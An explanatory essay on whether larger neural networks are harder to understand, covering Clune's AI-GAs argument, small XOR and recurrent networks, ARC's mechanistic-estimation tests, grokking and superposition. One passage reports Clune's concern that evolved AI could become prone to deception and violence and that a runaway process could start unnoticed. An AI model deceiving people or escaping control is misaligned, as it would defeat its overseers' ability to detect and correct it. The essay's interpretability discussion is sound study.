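# Are larger neural networks harder to understand, and does it matter how they are built?

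## What did Clune argue about inscrutable networks?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of small arithmetic steps. Programmers lay out the steps, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers used in them, adjusting them until the outputs come out right. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, but explaining how the network uses them to produce its outputs is much harder. This difficulty is called opacity, or inscrutability.

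In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, urged researchers to work on algorithms that would themselves invent general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. He granted that such AI would probably be harder to understand than AI that people assemble piece by piece, but added that large networks might be so opaque anyway that the difference would not matter. According to his CV, Clune is now a professor at the University of British Columbia and has been a co-founder of the venture Recursive since January 2026.

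### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which takes in several numbers and outputs one, its activation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. Then it applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though people often call all of them weights.

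Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, the hidden layers pass activations along, and the last layer produces the output. Without the ReLU rule, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

Training starts from roughly random parameters. The procedure feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with one example after another, often millions of times. Nothing in this procedure favors an orderly arrangement, and what the network learns ends up spread over the strengths of many connections.

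Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, 2016) describes how Dean Pomerleau, then a robotics student, ran into this problem in 1991. Pomerleau had trained a network to steer a Humvee by watching him drive. It worked until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved. Although he had access to the whole network, he found the cause only by extensively testing its responses to different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to tell where the road went, and the bridge had no grass.

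### A network small enough to read

The gap between having the numbers and having an explanation shows up even in a network with two hidden neurons. Take the task known as XOR ("exclusive or"): given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No single weighted sum can do this. One hidden layer of two ReLU neurons can, a layout that Kang uses in a university lecture on feedforward networks. One set of weights that works is:

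h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network is easy to explain. The neuron h₁ counts how many inputs are on, h₂ stays at zero unless both are on, and the output is the count, minus two if both are on. This explanation also lets us correctly predict that deleting h₂ will make the network wrongly output 2 for the last row.

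Now consider these weights instead:

y = 2.5 · ReLU(0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂) − 1.25 · ReLU(1.6x₁ + 1.6x₂ − 1.6)

This is the same function, because multiplying everything that enters a ReLU neuron by 0.4 and everything that leaves it by 2.5 does not change the output. But the counting is no longer obvious, and the 0.4 has no meaning until one notices the 2.5 that undoes it. A third network, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), gives the same four answers by a different method, in which one neuron is active when only the first input is on and the other when only the second is on. So one cannot tell which method a network uses from its answers or from a single weight.

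All three sets of weights were chosen by a person who knew what each neuron was for. The textbook chapter *Breaking Through* contrasts designing weights in this way with training them. A designer who knows the target function can work out a network to compute it, and the designer's plan explains how the network works. Training produces working weights without a plan, so somebody has to reconstruct one afterwards.

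There may be too many possible explanations to choose from. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and only 18 connections, to compute XOR. They tested every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they found an average of about 536 ways to read the neurons as logic gates ("and", "or" and so on) that agreed with the neurons' actual activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could be carrying them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

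The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, since Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm on different neurons as two incompatible explanations. They also accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Still, each explanation passed the kind of test that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, use on real systems. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of sub-network explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, so size is not the only factor. Perhaps the tests are too lenient, but complete access to a very small network was still not enough to settle how it works.

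The first XOR network above has nine parameters, counting the biases that are zero. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that many researchers studied in the 2010s, has about 60 million. Jason Yosinski, one of Clune's regular co-authors, told the science magazine Nautilus for its 2016 article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* that anyone claiming to understand AlexNet would need "some understanding of these 60 million numbers".

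### The manual path and AI-generating algorithms

Clune compared two routes to general AI. On what he called the manual path, researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, such as a better memory, a method for attending to the relevant part of an input, or a way to explore unfamiliar surroundings. He listed dozens of these and called the list very partial. Researchers must then combine the blocks into one machine, which Clune considered a Herculean task that the field rarely mentioned. The notable attempts so far had combined around six to thirteen blocks, but general AI might need hundreds, and blocks that work well in one combination may fail in another.

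On the "manual" path, people choose the modules and how they fit together, but training sets the weights, so Clune describes each module as a likely black box. The builders still know which module they included to store memories and which to make plans.

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would make those choices as well. It would learn for itself three things that researchers normally design:

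- The architecture, meaning which neurons there are and how they connect. Algorithms that search for good architectures already existed, and Clune reports that one of their products held the record on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.
- The learning algorithm, meaning the procedure by which the network improves with experience. An outer training process runs the network through many tasks and favours versions that pick up new tasks quickly.
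- The training environments. Clune and colleagues had built a system called POET that invents obstacle courses for a simulated robot, discards those that are too easy or too hard, and tries out robots trained on one course on the others.

Clune's model is Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced the human mind without a designer who understood it. Researchers would still give an AI-GA some starting material, which might include the types of neuron. In 2019 nobody had yet tried to combine the three kinds of learning, so there was no finished AI-GA to inspect. Clune thought it more likely than not that this path would reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain, and he wanted more people to work on it.

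### The passage on inscrutability

It is therefore surprising that Clune spends much of his section on safety and ethics arguing that AI-GAs are the more dangerous path. He warns that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process, which might take off without notice once someone combines the right ingredients with enough computing power. He also worries about the AI's values, because the builder has less control than someone who assembles a machine part by part, and an algorithm that makes agents compete for survival might produce AI prone to violence and deception.

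Clune thinks AI will probably be safer if its makers know how to build each part of it. He paraphrases the physicist Richard Feynman's point that people understand a thing better when they can build it. People would probably understand more about what each module is learning, and why, on the manual path than with an AI-GA, which is more likely to produce a very large black box.

Clune adds, however, that current networks are already black boxes, even though they are tiny and simple compared with those that general AI will probably require. Future networks will be bigger, with more intricate interacting parts, and Clune suggests that they "might be sufficiently inscrutable that it does not end up mattering" if AI-GAs are even more opaque. People will likely learn much about such systems eventually, but that might take many years. Clune concludes that the most critical factor for safety is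 likely how well people understand AI around the time they first produce very powerful AI.

The qualification divides into four steps:

1. Small networks are already opaque.
2. Larger networks with more interacting pieces will be more opaque.
3. Beyond some point, extra opacity stops mattering.
4. The understanding that counts is the understanding people have when very powerful AI arrives.

Clune cites research for his observation that small networks are opaque, but the passage offers no separate argument for his forecast that opacity will grow. The forecast also combines size with interconnection, although a network could grow by adding parts that hardly interact, or become more densely connected without growing.

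The claim that extra opacity stops mattering depends on a threshold that Clune leaves implicit, a minimum understanding that people need to catch a dangerous flaw in a system before they use it. If a system from the manual path already falls short of that minimum, an even more opaque one from an AI-GA does too, and the difference between them doesn't matter. But if every extra bit of understanding makes an accident a bit less likely, the difference always matters. Clune does not say which of these he has in mind. The step about timing adds a deadline, which makes a system more likely to fall short of any minimum. A network that would take ten years to understand is, for his purposes, opaque if nobody has ten years to study it.

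The passage is not a defence of AI-GAs. Clune says "might", and he never withdraws his statement that AI-GAs are more likely to produce a black box. If he is right about large networks, the manual path loses one of its advantages, but neither path becomes safer. He then calls for safety research specific to AI-GAs, "for all these reasons".

### What Clune had to go on

Clune cites twelve studies as evidence that current networks are opaque. Ten of them concern networks that process images, and he co-wrote seven. Earlier in the paper, he cites the same twelve as the beginnings of "AI neuroscience", the study of the insides of trained networks to see how they function. So his evidence that networks are hard to understand comes from people who were making some progress in understanding them.

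One of the twelve, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015), blamed the black-box problem on "the large number of interacting, non-linear parts", and added that modern networks are even harder to study because of their size. A part is non-linear, as ReLU is, when its output does not rise and fall in proportion to its input. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) gave the same pair of reasons, so the idea behind Clune's forecast was common in the field by 2019.

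But Yosinski and colleagues also built a tool that displayed every activation in a near-copy of AlexNet while a person moved objects in front of a webcam, and some of what they saw was easy to interpret. Some units responded to text, flowers or fruit. One responded to the faces of humans, cats and lions, even though no training image was labeled "face". Another responded most strongly to dog faces but also, for no evident reason, to flowers on a blanket. The nine training images that activated this unit most contained no flowers, so anyone who had looked only at those would have thought it just detected dogs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune pointed out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) that this was a general problem, because existing tools assumed that each neuron detects only one type of thing.

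Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that look to people like static or wavy lines, but a neural network labelled them "cheetah" or "starfish" with at least 99.6 percent confidence. Nobody could find the mistake by looking up the network's criteria for "cheetah", because no such list existed. Clune compared networks to an economy of six billion people, telling Nautilus in 2015 that you could know everything about each person and still not be able to say why something had happened in the economy. He thought researchers had perhaps "an Alan Greenspan level of understanding" of networks, referring to the former head of the US central bank, and nothing like a physicist's understanding.

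He had become somewhat more pessimistic by March 2019, two months before the paper. OpenAI and Google researchers had just released activation atlases, which map the visual concepts a network can represent. In *Introducing activation atlases*, OpenAI acknowledged a "limited understanding" of how networks make decisions internally. Clune called the atlases a useful step in the WIRED article *Shark or Baseball?* (2019), but said researchers were fighting a losing battle because networks were growing more complex much faster than the tools for interpreting them were improving.

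The findings above are decent evidence that the image networks of the 2010s were hard to understand. They are weaker evidence for the forecast, because they come from networks of roughly one generation and none of them measures how opacity changes as a network grows. Clune's remark to WIRED was an informed impression of a race between networks and tools, which is a slightly different matter, because tools can fall behind either when networks get harder to understand or when there are more and bigger networks to study.

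### Three questions inside one word

"Inscrutable" covers several difficulties, and the evidence on them does not have to agree. It helps to ask three questions separately.

Individual units differ in how easy they are to understand. One sentence is enough to describe what each hidden neuron in the first XOR network does. The face unit in Yosinski and colleagues' network is almost as easy to describe, but the unit for dog faces and flowers is not.

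Computing XOR takes two hidden neurons, but a decision in a large network may draw on thousands. Listing what each neuron responds to does not by itself explain the decision. Nautilus gave the example of neurons that respond to the outline of a face. Knowing this does not tell you what they contribute to deciding whose face it is.

Researchers could trace one behaviour of a network from input to output, through parts that are all readable, and still not know what the rest of the network does.

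Clune forecast larger networks whose parts interact more. People will explain a smaller share of a larger network with the same effort, and more interaction suggests that each computation will involve more parts. But neither change obviously makes a single part harder to understand, and a network with spare capacity could conceivably give each part a more clearly defined job.

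## Why is a network with a few hundred parameters already hard to understand?

In 2019, Clune described some networks with tens of millions of parameters as tiny and simple, but researchers have since had trouble understanding far smaller ones. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check AI systems for dangerous behaviour, presented a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC believed it more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters, but it had failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

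How bad this is depends on the word "fully", by which ARC means a good deal more than most people would.

### What could "full understanding" mean?

Most explanations of networks predict only part of what the network does. Pomerleau found that his steering network followed the grass beside the road. This is a good explanation because it predicts trouble at bridges, where there is no grass. But it doesn't predict how often the network will go wrong on an ordinary road, or show how much of its behaviour is unrelated to grass.

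In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of how well the network performs, based on reasoning from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. Even a very crude estimate counts, such as guessing, before any analysis, that a network choosing one of ten positions will be right 10 percent of the time. A better explanation gives a more accurate estimate.

The obvious alternative is random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the right answers. This requires no understanding of the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with an example in which a rough analysis of the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Someone relying on sampling will conclude that it nearly always outputs 1.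 A mechanistic estimator must treat those hundred inputs as exceptions until it finds an explanation for them in the weights.

Knowing why a system behaves as it does can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. In another of ARC's examples, a detector goes off only when three conditions hold at once. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, and the structure of the system shows that they are independent, so the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the whole system would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the conditions separately takes about three million.

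The easier of ARC's two tests for a mechanistic estimate compares its squared error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. Even this test is hard to pass, because the expected squared error of sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs, however complicated the network is.

The stricter test is surprise accounting, from the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures coincidences in bits. An event with a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise, so correctly calling a coin toss has one. The total is the surprise of everything the explainer had to check in the weights, plus whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy afterwards. Training is a search, and finding weights that work takes a certain number of bits of selection. ARC considers a network fully understood when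 the total surprise is no larger than that number. Somebody who ran the network on every possible input could predict its accuracy perfectly, but each right answer would add to the total because it would still be an unexplained coincidence.

Neither test requires an explanation that a person can follow. The Alignment Research Center expects that an explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and it wants an algorithm to read such explanations. So a network could pass both tests and still be inscrutable in Clune's sense, or fail both even though people understand it well enough to fix a particular fault.

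Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand something only when they have a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has no known short list of rules for playing well, and whichever few rules a player picks, the ones left out still matter a lot. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that do what people do to resemble Go, because the world is full of facts that can't be derived from other facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that deals with balloons has to store such facts, and no summary can eliminate them.

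On this view, people do understand the recipe for making a network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to read such code. They can also adapt the recipe to other tasks, which they can't do with a list of trained weights. Lillicrap and Kording allow that somebody may one day find a compact way to describe trained networks, but they think it is also possible that none exists.

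ARC's networks perform tasks that have short descriptions, such as finding the second-largest of ten numbers. If a network for that task is hard to understand, the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of the world.

### Two numbers and ten parameters

ARC has spent the most time on networks for that task. The network takes a list of n numbers and must give the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, the answer is the first position, which programmers call position 0.

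These are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and carry a memory from step to step. The memory h consists of the activations of d hidden neurons:

h₀ = 0
hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, n − 1
scores = W_oh hₙ

At each step, the network multiplies its memory by one table of weights, W_hh, and the new number by another, W_hi. It adds the results and replaces anything negative with zero. After the last number, a third table, W_oh, turns the memory into one score per position, and the network answers with the highest-scoring position. With d neurons and n numbers, the three tables hold d² + d + nd parameters. Two neurons and two numbers give 10 parameters, four neurons and three numbers give 32, and sixteen neurons and ten numbers give 432.

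With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. A person can design the 10-parameter network by hand, as *AlgZoo* shows. One neuron holds ReLU(x₀) after the first step and ReLU(x₁ − x₀) after the second. The other holds ReLU(−x₀) and then ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for position 0 is the first neuron's final value minus the other's, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for position 1 is the negative of that. Given 3 and 5, the network scores position 0 at 2 and position 1 at −2, so it correctly picks the 3.

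The trained network does nearly the same thing, but the numbers are slightly off. The second XOR network in the previous section showed that one can rescale a ReLU neuron without changing what the network computes. After rescaling, and for a positive x₀, the two neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁), where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. With u and v for the (positive) strengths with which the neurons affect the scores, there are three cases:

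| Where x₁ lies | Neurons that are on | Score for position 1 minus score for position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| above r·x₀ | first | u(p·x₀ − x₁) |
| between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | both | (up + vr)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ |
| below p·x₀ | second | v(r·x₀ − x₁) |

Position 1 should win exactly when x₁ is smaller than x₀. The top and bottom rows give the right answer whatever the exact weights. The middle row contains the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer switches, so it is correct everywhere only if up + vr equals u + v. In the hand-built network, p and r are both 1, so the case in the middle row never arises.

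A negative x₀ gives three more cases of the same kind, making six regions in all. In the two middle regions, the trained coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network therefore errs only in two thin slivers next to the line x₀ = x₁. Together the slivers cover about 1 part in 2π × 2¹¹ of the plane around the origin, so we would expect one error in about 13,000 inputs. The measured rate is very close to this, and finding it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

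The surprise adds up to about 40 bits. The signs of ten weights, and whether each of the four memory weights is larger or smaller than 1, account for 14 bits. Comparisons between the coefficients in the four outer regions account for 4, and the two near-equalities for 11 each. Hilton considers it plausible that training needed about that much selection, since making those coefficients match probably took some optimization, and he is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

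### Why checking every region stops working

The method was brute force. A ReLU neuron is on when its total input is positive and off otherwise. For any given pattern of on and off neurons at each step, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of its inputs. Different patterns give different weighted sums, so explaining the network this way means examining every one.

If a network has d neurons and runs for n steps, each neuron can be on or off at each step, so there are at most 2^(dn) patterns. That maximum is 16 for the 10-parameter network, 4,096 for the 32-parameter one, and about 10⁴⁸ for the 432-parameter one.

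The real numbers are much lower because neurons do not switch independently. The smallest network reaches only 6 of its 16 patterns. At the first step, every neuron receives only x₀ and there are no biases, so the sign of x₀ decides the state of every neuron. Sixteen neurons then have two possible patterns instead of 65,536. At later steps, each neuron's switching point is a flat cut through the space of inputs, and the number of cuts limits the number of pieces. For instance, k lines through one point divide a plane into 2k sectors, far fewer than 2ᵏ. In t dimensions, 16 cuts through the origin make at most 2[C(15, 0) + … + C(15, t − 1)] pieces, where C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of 15. Multiplying these limits over the ten steps lowers the upper limit for the 432-parameter network from 10⁴⁸ to about 10³³.

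This is still only a maximum, and the trained network may use a tiny fraction of it. But the length of its explanation is also limited by the amount of selection that went into the network. That amount can't exceed what the weights can hold, which is 13,824 bits for 432 weights at 32 bits each. An explanation that uses even one bit per region exceeds that limit after about 14,000 regions. *AlgZoo* points out that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, while the number of weights does not. Sampling avoids this problem because each run takes the same amount of compute however many regions there are.

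### From 32 parameters to 432

The network with 32 parameters is right 98.5 percent of the time, and ARC already considered a purely brute-force account of it inadequate. The team noticed approximate symmetries, which let them handle several regions with one calculation. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and these roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. Hilton thinks this is more or less a full understanding, but is less sure than for the smallest network. The team also used the analysis to build by hand an improved version that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

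Sixteen neurons and ten numbers were too many for this approach, so the team looked for neurons with recognisable jobs, as most interpretability researchers do. They found some. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit that keeps track of the largest number so far. Neuron 4 records by how much the newest number beats the old record, and neuron 2 holds the record from one step earlier:

| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
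|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 6, for example, approximately computes the largest of all the numbers except the second most recent, minus the most recent number. Such "leave-one-out" maximums help with the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-design a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained network.

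But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained one cannot be a direct copy of the design. Five of its neurons are readable, though their descriptions are only approximate, and the errors are larger for the more complicated neurons. Most of the other eleven are densely connected to the rest, and the team could not match them to neurons in the design. ARC did not end up with an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Hilton says even matching random sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

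Keane, one of several readers who took up the post's challenge, sorted the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and a few special cases, and found that neuron 7 does a fairly clean comparison with the running maximum. Keane added that there was definitely more to the picture. This account is progress if an explanation only has to predict some of the network's behaviour, but it falls short of ARC's standard for the same reason ARC's own attempt did.

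An explanation of this network also might not apply to another network trained on the same task. Huang and Rajan (2026) examined thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision tasks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They found that networks that perform equally well can work in very different ways internally. ARC therefore provides several versions of its 432-parameter network from separate training runs, and expects a good method to work on all of them.

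### A much larger network that researchers did explain

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to understand. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains a network that, going by its dimensions, has about 226,000 parameters, more than 500 times as many as ARC's unsolved one. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, and it does addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

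The network turns out to use the clock almost literally. It converts each number a into an angle wa, where w is a whole multiple k of 2π/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then adds the angles of the two inputs with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single value of w, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, nearly a tie. The network instead adds up five waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which all peak together only at the right answer.

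Nanda and colleagues checked this by altering the network. They found that 433 of its 512 hidden neurons each closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss, the measure of error used in training, by only 3 percent and did not affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70 percent, which suggests the rest was mostly noise.

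Several things made this possible. There are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so the team could look at the network's behaviour on all of them at once. Mathematicians had long ago worked out how to split a pattern into waves, so once the team noticed that everything in the network was periodic, they had the right tool. The network also had plenty of room. With 512 neurons for five frequencies, most neurons could deal with just one, whereas the recurrent network has to handle ten positions with 16 neurons. (The idea that networks with too little room make their neurons share jobs gets a section of its own.)

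Training also helped by leaving the network with a single algorithm. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the trigonometric method alongside the memorised answers. A standard penalty on large weights then removed those answers. Without that penalty or something similar, the network never learned the general rule.

Nanda and colleagues say that they "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm, but their standard is looser than ARC's. Their formulas do not fit the other 79 neurons as well, and the five waves leave 5 percent of the variation in the scores unexplained. They also tested their explanation by running altered versions of the network, while ARC would want to deduce the accuracy from the weights. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the work took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks.

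The discovery has held up reasonably well. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) took a similar approach to other operations that, like clock addition, combine two elements of a set into a third. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same trigonometry in a network that generates images. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings produced different circuits for clock addition, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers them.

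Researchers may pick networks they already expect to be able to explain, so Stephen Casper set two puzzles in which solvers received a trained network without being told the rule behind its training labels. According to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, solvers recovered the rule for an image network, which put pictures that were very similar to or very different from one particular image in one class and the rest in the other. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the solvers explain how a small transformer assigns its labels but say they could not find the original rule, and argue that the network had never learned it. They understood the network without finding out what its trainer had wanted it to do, an ability that would be useful if an important system ever did something its trainer had not intended.

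### Perfect access to a microprocessor

When researchers fail to explain a network, either it has no good explanation or their methods missed it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system whose workings were already known. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor chip used in the Apple I. The simulation could start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which ran on the Atari game console's closely related chip.

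Jonas and Kording had complete data, which neuroscientists lack, and they still learned little. They removed transistors one at a time to see which games would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. A few hundred at most mattered to some games and not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that one game needs while starting up and another doesn't, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Other transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness, so the correlation was a misleading clue to their function.

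Some findings were correct. The methods picked up the chip's clock signal and the signal that marks whether it is reading from or writing to memory. But they did not lead to the explanation that computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that adds them. In that explanation, adders are made of logic gates, and gates are made of transistors.

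The experiment is a warning about tests that interpretability researchers also use, such as deleting a neuron or finding the inputs that activate it. It is weaker evidence about whether networks have an explanation to find. Engineers designed the chip in modules so that they could understand it, but nobody designed the sixteen neurons that way. The experiment's methods also predate most work on circuits inside networks. Jonas and Kording themselves suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had performed a single operation repeatedly, which is roughly the situation Nanda and colleagues had with addition.

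ARC's executive director is optimistic that trained networks have explanations, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity they found. *Returning to ARC* describes GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, as "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic", but argues that it differs from other computations only in being more complex. The director is much less confident that anyone can find an explanation for it with reasonable effort, and puts the odds at less than 50-50. This is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's view, because ARC allows an explanation to be as long as the network, so a large model may well have a complete explanation that no human could ever take in.

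### From small networks to large ones

Hilton argues that fully understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the tasks in ARC's collection. That seems right. If ARC's tests are the standard, networks are already opaque at a few hundred parameters, and no current method comes close to fully explaining a model with billions.

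Larger networks are not always harder to understand. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of untrained networks, whose weights are still random, from the weights alone. It does this by tracking the mean, spread and some finer statistics of the activations from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which have 327,680 weights, this method beat sampling over a huge range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. A random network with hundreds of thousands of parameters can therefore pass the test that a trained network with 432 parameters fails.

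It even gets easier as the layers become wider. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. In a wide random network, the quirks of individual neurons mostly average out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training creates specific patterns that don't average out, and that the method would have to be given the ones to track. Nobody yet knows how to do that in general for trained networks.

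Depth, unlike width, makes it harder for formulas to match sampling. ARC later set up a public contest on random networks, and its first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd of 311, reports in *Predicting a network without running* that clever sampling was still the best published method in that phase. jamesrahenry also found that formulas matched sampling to greater depths in wider networks, from about 24 layers at a width of 64 to more than 48 at a width of 1,024. This result comes from one entrant's experiment, but it agrees with the theory.

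The recurrent networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) may therefore be unusually hard to understand for their size. They apply the same weights at every step, so 432 parameters produce a computation ten steps deep. For this reason, ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder to understand than ordinary ones, even before training. A large model has far more parts, but some of them may perform computations as orderly as clock addition.

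The failure at 432 parameters is even weaker evidence against partial accounts of large models. Hilton contrasts "fully understanding slightly complex models" with "partially understanding incredibly complex models", and thinks ambitious researchers have put too little work into the former. A partial account might only have to identify where a model represents some fact, or explain one kind of mistake, without predicting the model's overall accuracy. Even in ARC's unsolved network, people can describe five neurons in a sentence each, and a researcher who only wanted to know how the network keeps track of the largest number would consider the work finished.

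That researcher could not explain why the network gives a wrong answer about one time in twenty, or predict which lists it will get wrong. A partial explanation of a large model can have the same gap, and someone worried about rare but dangerous behaviour needs to know whether that behaviour could come from the unexplained part.

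## Are the neurons of a network really tangled?

The sixteen neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network handle ten positions, and nobody has worked out what most of the neurons do. For several years, many interpretability researchers believed that large networks were hard to understand for a similar reason. They thought that a network represents far more things than it has neurons, so each neuron has several unrelated jobs. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped introduce this idea argued that it was mostly wrong.

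### A neuron for cats and cars

The idea draws heavily on research into InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined its neurons one by one and found many with clear functions. Some detect curves, for example, each at a different angle. When the team rotated an image of a curve, one of these neurons gradually stopped responding and the next one started. The team also made curve detectors by setting weights by hand, and these behaved much like the originals.

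Neuron 4e:55 was harder to explain. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and nothing in between, which suggests that it isn't responding to some subtle property they share, such as sleekness. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that people see as unrelated.

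Polysemantic neurons also make the connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 pairs of meanings. A strong weight from 4e:55 to a neuron for wheels would make sense for cars, but cats would also activate the wheel neuron unless something else cancelled the effect.

Olah and colleagues found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across neurons that mainly detected dogs. They suspected that this let the network use fewer neurons, and they named the phenomenon superposition.

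Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. For instance, a network can multiply two numbers x and y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Some of its neurons will then respond to x + y, so they become active when either number is large. Someone testing x and y separately would conclude that each of these neurons represents two things, even if the network has enough neurons to represent them separately.

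### How to fit many features into few neurons

The activations of d neurons are a list of d numbers, or a point in a space of d dimensions. The simplest way to store features is to give each its own neuron. More generally, a feature can be a direction, which is a pattern of activation across many neurons. The network stores the feature by adding its pattern to the activations. To read the feature back, it takes the dot product of the activations and the pattern, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products.

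If two directions are perpendicular, their dot product is 0 and the features they represent don't interfere. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular.

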